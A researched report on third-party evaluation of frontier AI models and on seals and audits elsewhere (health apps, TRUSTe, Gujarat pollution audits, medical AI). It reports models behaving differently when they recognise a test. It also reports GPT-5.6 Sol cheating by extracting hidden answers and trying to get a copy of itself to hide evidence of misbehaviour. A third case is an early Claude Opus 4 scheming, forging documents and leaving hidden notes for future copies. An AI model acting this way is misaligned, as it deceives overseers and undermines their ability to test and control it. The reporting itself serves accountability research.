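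The Frontier Model Forum thinks developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary". Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled connection. They consider the access level they call AL2 "clearly within reach" for today's companies.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators need deeper access partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass every one and still be dangerous. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. Removing o3's remarks about being tested from its reasoning raised its rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary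 test could therefore have understated o3's rate of covert action in these scenarios by almost half.

The researchers could do this only because they could edit the model's reasoning, which black-box access doesn't normally allow. Even reading the reasoning doesn't always reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases where the model hadn't mentioned it. The model mentioned it openly in only 0.8% of cases.

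Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule. But much of its evidence comes from Anthropic's own research and from joint work with OpenAI, so those developers can hardly dismiss it as an outsider's speculation.

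The developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators check whether a model recognised the test and report what they find. It cites Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, in which the model had reason to think that high scores might block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5, but it does not specifically promise the access to internal activity that Apollo wants.

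### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. OpenAI provided the final version, a separate version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire about its safety practices.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. It gives a model software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. The time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

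| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the most reassuring finding of an outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own figures. METR disclosed this, which lets readers discount the finding, but a short summary in a system card could easily omit the disclosure.

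OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it encouraging that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, but said a future model with fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator can't rule that out by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

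Developers can also influence how outsiders run their tests. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its coding tool. This is mostly sensible, because a poor setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. In a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, models performed up to 59% better when they could process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million.

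The playbook also gives good advice on reporting. OpenAI wants evaluators to state exactly what they tested, how much computing power they used and how they handled cheating. But its list of recommended details does not include who paid for the test or whether the developer approved the report.

### The developer's review

METR disclosed at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish the parts based only on public information.

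The same arrangement had applied to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. After an earlier report, evidently on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed some of the material removed during the review, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato said none of the cuts affected the conclusions. These reports are better evidence than the Evolv scanner report, whose public version omitted a bad score without telling readers. But readers can't see the missing material, so they still have to take METR's word for what the review changed.

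The public can't learn much from METR's silence about a model. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. Staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and METR warns that even confirming it has no access to a model can reveal something. Developers would probably share less without these precautions. But if METR hasn't criticised a new model, METR may have found no problems, may never have seen the model, or may not be free to discuss it.

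The developer writes the system card, so it chooses which findings to include and how much space they get. OpenAI says it supports evaluators publishing more detailed work of their own, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. An accuracy review can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute a finding before the public sees it. The excerpts from OpenAI's contracts don't limit its power of approval to factual errors.

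### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline payment. Although OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, an assessor's next contract still could.

METR declines payment for its evaluations, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, which it would otherwise have to buy. According to METR, its funding comes mainly from donations, and it can't accept any from employees of leading AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the most powerful models in the EU. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

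METR is only partly independent. OpenAI can't put it out of business by cancelling a contract, but could choose not to invite it back. METR's right to publish is secure only for conclusions that rest on public information.

Other evaluators' independence is harder to judge. Apollo Research's May 2026 proposals cover access but not fees or the right to publish. The Frontier Model Forum calls for confidentiality agreements and "sustainable funding models" but doesn't recommend specific terms for payment or publication.

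### Evaluators who said no

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, either publicly or within the company. Anthropic reported this advice in its system card. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived people at high rates. The model tried to write self-spreading programs, invented legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

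Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to a fault that it had also noticed, which made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It said it had since corrected the fault, and it released a later version in May 2025. The system card doesn't describe Apollo repeating its tests on that version. Apollo's tests were real vetting of the early version, which failed them, but they were not an endorsement of the released version. The public had to rely mainly on Anthropic for evidence that the correction had worked.

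METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

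METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether one of its models might sabotage people's work. It accepted that the risk was very low but disputed several of the supporting claims. Two months later, METR reviewed another Anthropic report on the same model. It agreed that the risk described there was very low too, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Judging by the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was expected to revise that report, and METR published its review of the original alongside an updated review so readers could see what it had first objected to.

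Some recent tests go beyond the model. In March 2026, a METR employee reported on three weeks spent attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also involved an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Both companies deserve some credit for allowing these criticisms to appear. But outsiders cannot tell how often evaluators object, because a developer that blocked a critical report could also hide its existence from the public. Evaluators also cannot veto a release, so Anthropic did not have to follow Apollo's advice.

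### Testing a model is not approving it

Developers and evaluators have both warned against treating participation as approval. OpenAI invited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It wrote in the system card that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". An expert who reported alarming behaviour and opposed the release would still have been one of the experts who tested GPT-4.

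METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, also had early access to GPT-4 and to Anthropic's Claude. Some people later assumed that it had audited both models. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, writing, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell the public what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release the models.

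METR's access and published reports have improved a great deal since then, but in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still said that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It also called the arrangement an excellent step forward, because both sides could try out methods without the friction of a formal relationship. An informal test can produce valuable evidence even if nobody has to act on it, so the two statements are compatible.

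Long lists of outside partners make misunderstanding more likely. In its description of external testing, OpenAI also mentions its work with American and British government testers, its Global Physician Network and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI accurately presents these as different kinds of expertise. But the government testers try to break its safeguards, while members of the wellbeing council advise the company, and a hurried reader could easily assume that everyone on the list had tested the models.

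### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer's employees, who know which questions to ask and where the problems are. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

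The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

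Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may reasonably discipline employees who mishandle secrets, even in conversations with an evaluator it trusts. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after such conversations may share less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. That would matter for METR's work, since in June it had praised OpenAI's willingness to share internal incidents. The dismissals didn't publicly end the two organisations' cooperation. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring systems 13 days later, though it may have done much of that work before the dismissals.

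### The statement against Anthropic

Experts can also lend their credibility to criticism. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

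The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary. People can check some of these judgements about the company's conduct without access to a model. They can use the public record to check whether Anthropic abandoned a promise, though whether it had good reasons is open to argument.

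Signing a statement doesn't involve testing anything. A famous scientist's signature is no better evidence that Claude is dangerous than the same scientist's testimonial would be that it is safe. The number of signatures adds less than it seems to, because everyone read the same text and the organisers published only the names of people who agreed. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, which makes it less likely that they all signed out of loyalty to one camp, though they may have had very different reasons. Someone who wants to know what a particular Claude model can do will learn more from METR's reviews, including the parts that favour Anthropic.

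### What the law requires

European rules come closest to making outside evaluation compulsory. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user might, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to testing them internally.

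The Code lets a company skip the outside test in two main cases: if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company must also send the European AI Office any available reports from its outside evaluators, or explain why it had none. The Office may therefore see findings that the public doesn't.

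Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance with the Act in another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, so a test lasting less than a week, like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, would now be hard to justify for a major new model. The meaning of "appropriate" access is still open to interpretation, and Apollo Research wants the EU to issue guidelines that include access to a model's internal activity.

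California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a company can comply by reporting that there was none. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that seriously exaggerated an outside test could face a penalty.

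The California law also protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about serious dangers. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to one of them may have less protection than one who takes it to the government.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and also lets a developer release a model that no outsider has examined.

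## Do seals, audits and accreditation sort good products from bad?

A product may carry a seal or certificate from someone other than its developer, even where no law requires an outside examination. Buyers can learn something from the seal only if good products get it more often than bad ones, which researchers can check by testing the products. Hardly anyone has done this for AI, but researchers have tested seals on health apps and websites, and economists ran an unusually thorough experiment on factory audits in India.

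### Health apps accredited by the NHS

In March 2013, England's National Health Service (NHS) opened its Health Apps Library, a list of apps that it had appraised for clinical safety and compliance with data protection law. The library was meant to let doctors recommend apps to patients with confidence. On privacy, the NHS relied mostly on what developers told it. It asked them to declare what data their apps transmitted and to prove that they had registered with the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Developers who register promise to follow the law, but registration doesn't test whether their apps comply.

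*Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues, 2015) tested 79 of the 88 apps in the library in July 2013. For six months, two researchers used the apps as patients might, entering invented personal and medical details and trying every feature. They routed the phones' internet traffic through their own equipment so they could read everything the apps sent, even when encrypted. They also copied the files stored on the phones and compared what they found with the apps' privacy policies.

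| Privacy problem | Apps affected |
|---|---|
| Stored personal or sensitive details on the phone without encryption | 42 of 79 |
| Sent identifying details over the internet without encryption | 23 of the 35 that sent such details |
| Sent identifying details but had no privacy policy | 7 of 35 |
| Sent data that the privacy policy didn't mention | 38 of the 49 that sent data and had a policy |
| Let outsiders reach users' online records without permission | 2 of 79 |

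Four apps sent people's identities and health information together without encryption. The researchers found no sign of malice, and no app sent anything its policy had promised not to send. All the faults fell under a published list of the top ten risks in mobile software, and many took little technical knowledge to find, so the library could have caught them by testing the apps.

Huckvale and colleagues didn't run the same tests on apps outside the NHS library, so the accredited apps may still have been better than average. They also examined privacy, not whether the apps gave safe medical advice. But a patient could reasonably have assumed that an accredited app would encrypt their name and password, and often it didn't. Similarly, Happtique, an American company that certified health apps, suspended its programme in late 2013 after some approved apps turned out to be sending personal information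 without encryption.

### Websites with a TRUSTe seal

For websites, we do have a comparison of products with and without a seal. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that appeared on the sites of Microsoft, eBay and many smaller companies. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million of the most popular sites on the web.

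Edelman judged the sites by data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them automatically. It entered a new email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. The table includes a rival seal, BBBOnLine, from the Better Business Bureau:

| Sites | Untrustworthy | Total | Share |
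|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 13,196 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal less than half as often as untrustworthy ones (a likelihood ratio of about 0.45), so the seal was evidence against a site. Someone who thought a site had a 30% chance of being trustworthy should have lowered that to about 16% after seeing the seal.

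#### Why weak sellers want a lenient seal

Economists call this pattern adverse selection. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A well-known, honest shop might earn only $3,000 more with it, because customers already trust the shop. An obscure site that makes its money by selling users' email addresses might earn $20,000 more. If both can pass, only the obscure site has a reason to pay. A strict certifier would make the seal less attractive to that site by requiring it to stop selling the addresses.

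TRUSTe was lenient. It relied largely on what sites said about themselves and on complaints from users, and it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of Edelman's study, and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Sites paid TRUSTe for certification, so it lost revenue when it refused a site and lost little, at least at first, when it approved a bad one.

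People can take years to stop trusting a worthless seal if the first companies to display it are reputable. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so these figures depend on the assumption that sites hadn't changed.

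TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's findings, because if applicants are worse than average to begin with, the 88% who pass can still be worse than average even if each has improved.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy policies and consent, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users take a seal as a sign of good business practices generally. The study is therefore a fair test of what users probably inferred from the seal, but not of whether TRUSTe applied its own rules.

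BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its sites did better in the table, but three bad sites are too few to show that its seal worked. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that BBBOnLine's sites did worse, and chance could explain either result. BBBOnLine also had trouble growing. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later stopped accepting new ones.

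### Factory audits in Gujarat

TRUSTe's problem could have been a lack of skill or staff, which paying it differently would not have fixed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat separated skill from incentives. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid, then measured whether they told the truth.

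From 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

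The average audit fee was about 24,000 rupees, or $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system:

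| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

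Staff from engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that anyone would check.

#### What the auditors had been reporting

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

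The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, which shows that they already knew how to measure pollution.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary), and most of the drop was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the usual system strongly influenced the 0.21 estimate. Capping their readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think the readings were real.

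The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because honest audits reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants only slightly over the limit.

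The new system cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They couldn't tell how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The parts also seem to depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, the auditors have a reason to stay lenient even if someone checks a few readings, and without any checks they can take the higher fee and invent the numbers.

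Two years may also have been too short for people to find ways around the system, for instance by bribing the staff who repeated the measurements.

### Could the same reform work for AI?

Much of the Gujarat pollution system could also be applied to AI products. A regulator or an association of hospitals could assign an evaluator to each product, pay the evaluator a fixed fee from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. The developer could not then reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

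Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. They exposed false reports in Gujarat because two honest people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and because the law set a limit for each pollutant. AI evaluators often have neither an agreed measure nor an agreed limit. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. If a second evaluator got a very different answer, nobody could tell whether the first had been lenient or had made another reasonable choice.

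A second evaluator could still rerun the first one's test with the same questions and scoring. That would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not a test that was too easy. Bonuses for matching the second evaluator's results might do harm, since the safest way to earn one would be to run the standard tests and avoid looking for dangers nobody had thought of.

#### Project AIR

The performance of some medical AI can be measured almost as clearly as pollution. CT scans show whether a patient has a lung nodule, so researchers can use them to check how well software finds nodules on ordinary chest X-rays. Project AIR, led by Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues, did this for several products at once, using images from seven Dutch hospitals. The products' developers had not seen the test images. The results appeared in the journal Radiology in 2024.

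Seven products analyzed the chest X-rays of 386 patients for nodules, and 17 human readers examined a sample of the same images. The readers' average AUC was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four products scored higher, from 0.86 to 0.93, and the other three showed no clear difference from the readers. A hospital could use these results to choose between products.

The researchers chose the test and held the images, so a vendor couldn't pick a favourable set of patients or train its software on the answers. But vendors could decline to take part, and only nine of the 17 eligible products were tested, including two that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The selection probably works in the opposite direction from TRUSTe's, because a vendor that expects a poor score has a reason to avoid a hard test with published results. The tested products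 may therefore be better than the untested ones. Some vendors may have declined for other reasons, such as a lack of staff, so a missing score is only weak evidence against a product.

Comparisons like this are expensive to set up because experts have to collect the scans and establish the right answers, but testing another product on the same images costs much less. The researchers need to add new images from time to time because vendors who resubmit improved versions may gradually fit their software to the old images. The test measures only accuracy, not whether patients benefit.

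### The Coalition for Health AI

The most ambitious American plan for independent testing of medical AI was a national network of "assurance labs", proposed in late 2023 by the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit with about 3,000 member organisations. Outsiders would test AI products at these labs before hospitals bought them. The Biden administration promoted the idea because the FDA lacked the staff to do all the testing itself. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs around the country, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

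In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss how the labs would work. They were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay for the tests, and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

#### Who pays for CHAI and who runs it

Much of CHAI's money and leadership has come from organisations with a stake in medical AI. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Clinic, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. One start-up said some young companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Microsoft's chief scientific officer sat on the board. Two senior federal health officials also held non-voting seats until July 2024.

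Critics thought this would let established companies judge their competitors. The investment firm a16z, which backs health start-ups, argued that large companies would control who could enter the market. In a letter to the federal health department, Republican lawmakers said they were "particularly troubled" by the prospect of fee-based labs and warned of a significant conflict of interest, according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

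The Trump administration went further in October 2025, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused CHAI of building a "regulatory cartel" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*). His deputy, Jim O'Neill, objected that companies might feel compelled to hand their work to competitors for analysis (Gizmodo, *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

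Anderson replied that CHAI's members include start-ups and smaller healthcare providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025), and that CHAI had met government officials at their request. Calling CHAI a cartel seems exaggerated, since it had no legal power over anyone and never got its network of labs running. But a long list of members doesn't settle who would examine whose product, and the critics had a reasonable point about that, even though some of them had investments or political aims. CHAI could have addressed the concern by assigning products to labs at random and barring labs with a stake in a competing product.

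#### From testing products to overseeing them

By then CHAI had already given up on the labs. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed around the start of 2025 because hospitals were more worried about monitoring AI after they had installed it. One of the country's best-funded hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a few models. Their concern is sensible, since a product can pass a test and then perform badly on a particular hospital's patients, as Epic's first sepsis model did. But monitoring reveals a bad product only after the hospital has used it on patients.

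CHAI did support one project that resembled a lab. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with BeeKeeper AI, which would test different vendors' heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools, Icahn and Morehouse. The models would run inside a secure system on data without patients' names. Such a system could ease the common objection that outside testing requires vendors to expose their software or hospitals to expose patient records, but it leaves open who pays for the tests and whether bad results become public.

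CHAI also began vetting companies that help hospitals manage their AI, and some of them described themselves as certified by CHAI. In February 2026, CHAI told them to stop doing so immediately, saying the change was part of a rebranding. If any of these companies share revenue with CHAI, CHAI earns more when they sell more, the same kind of incentive TRUSTe had.

CHAI has separately promoted a public registry of "model cards", in which vendors describe their products using a standard template, sharing as much as they can without revealing trade secrets. A hospital can compare products more easily if every vendor answers the same questions, but the answers come from the vendors, much as the declarations in the NHS library came from app developers.

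#### The Joint Commission's certificate

In June 2025, CHAI announced a partnership with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and sets standards for them. They aimed to bring guidance on AI to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations, according to the Joint Commission (2025). That September they published joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, and in June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals under the same name.

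To earn the Joint Commission's certification, a hospital has to show that it has a governance structure for AI, protects its data, looks for risks and bias, monitors the tools it uses, and trains its staff. The programme doesn't validate or certify individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The hospital holds the information about how each tool performs and decides which tools the rules cover. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that a washing machine with AI would not need review but a CT scanner probably would, and called this "an organizational interpretation".

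The Joint Commission considered stricter rules about who should oversee AI, but dropped them because small rural hospitals have so few staff that the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler. This is a fair concession to cost and scarce expertise, since a rule that only large hospitals could meet would deny the certificate to many places that use AI carefully. But when hospitals can decide more for themselves, the certificate is weaker evidence of what they checked.

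In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn the certificate. In its announcement to patients, the network says that it evaluates and monitors AI tools for safety, performance and possible bias. The Joint Commission had only reviewed how the hospitals manage those tools, but patients could easily conclude that it had tested the tools themselves.

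A hospital that keeps a register of its AI and watches the results should notice a failing product sooner, so the certificate may well do some good. Researchers could test this by comparing certified and uncertified hospitals, as Edelman compared websites, and counting how often each group kept using tools that performed badly. Evidence about the products themselves is still needed. In December 2026, Anderson said the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that the tools work, according to Hughes (2026) in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. Several states are setting up "sandboxes", programmes for testing healthcare AI, while federal regulation stalls.

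### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

Pre-release testing of frontier models resembles Gujarat's usual audit system more than the reformed one, because developers choose their evaluators and often approve the reports. But some evaluators take no fee, and several have published findings unfavorable to the developer.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would get deep access to confidential information and check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

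The lack of an agreed measure matters less when an auditor is checking a company's claims. Experts may disagree about how dangerous a model is, but an auditor can establish whether the company tested the version it released, ran all the tests it described and left out any bad results. An auditor could also repeat a random fifth of those tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Somebody would still have to judge whether the company had chosen the right tests.

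The choice of auditor matters at least as much as the depth of access. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and giving developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A developer that could choose among several approved certifiers would have good reason to prefer a lenient one, and the legal protection would strengthen that incentive. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over its auditors, and most of them still misreported.

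Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to do roughly the same job, but a team that specialises in biological weapons can't easily replace one that studies deception. An outside body could still choose from the qualified teams in each field, and keep a team with the same developer for a few years to give it time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits. More secure funding might also persuade more people to become evaluators.

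Cost is a weaker objection to auditing frontier models than to auditing medical software. Frontier developers spend so much on computing that even a large audit would add little to their costs. A small start-up that sells one product to hospitals might struggle with the same bill, so a common fund could pay for audits and charge developers according to their size.

Developers also know things about their models that an outsider would struggle to discover. An auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions without the owner's help, but METR learned about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour inside OpenAI because OpenAI told it. A company may be less forthcoming with an auditor it didn't choose and can't restrain. One solution is for evaluators invited by the company to keep exploring new risks with its help, while an assigned auditor checks the claims on which a decision to release the model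 depends.

Publishing an auditor's full findings would sometimes be dangerous, for instance if they showed how to get a model to help with a weapon. The Gujarat reports went to the regulator, not the public, and the most polluting plants still cut their pollution. An AI auditor could send its full report to a government office without the developer's edits, and publish only the verdict and the tests behind it. The European AI Office already receives some evaluators' reports. Whether that makes models safer will depend on what the office does when a report finds problems, just as the results in Gujarat depended on what the regulator did.

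## How can an outsider check a particular endorsement?

People who can't commission their own audit can learn a lot about an endorsement from public records. The seven checks below help them judge how readily the endorser would have approved a bad product, and so how high the likelihood ratio could be. Every record has gaps, so finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Check | Where to look | What the record misses |
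|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is the claim, and which version does it cover? | The paper's abstract and methods, or the system card | Changes to the product since the test |
| 2. What did the endorser do? | Author contributions, acknowledgements, reviewers' reports | Work that people describe vaguely or not at all |
| 3. Who employs and pays the endorser? | Competing-interests statements, Open Payments | Ties that nobody declared and payments the law doesn't cover |
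| 4. Who designed the test and held the answers? | The paper's methods, trial registries, published test code | The original plans of studies that nobody registered |
| 5. Could the endorser have published a negative verdict, and have they ever given one? | Contract terms, system cards, the endorser's earlier papers | Private refusals and reports that a developer blocked |
| 6. How many experts did the developer ask? | Acknowledgements, system cards, trial registries | Experts who declined or disagreed |
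| 7. Has anyone unconnected repeated the result? | PubMed, citation searches, code repositories | Failed attempts that nobody published |

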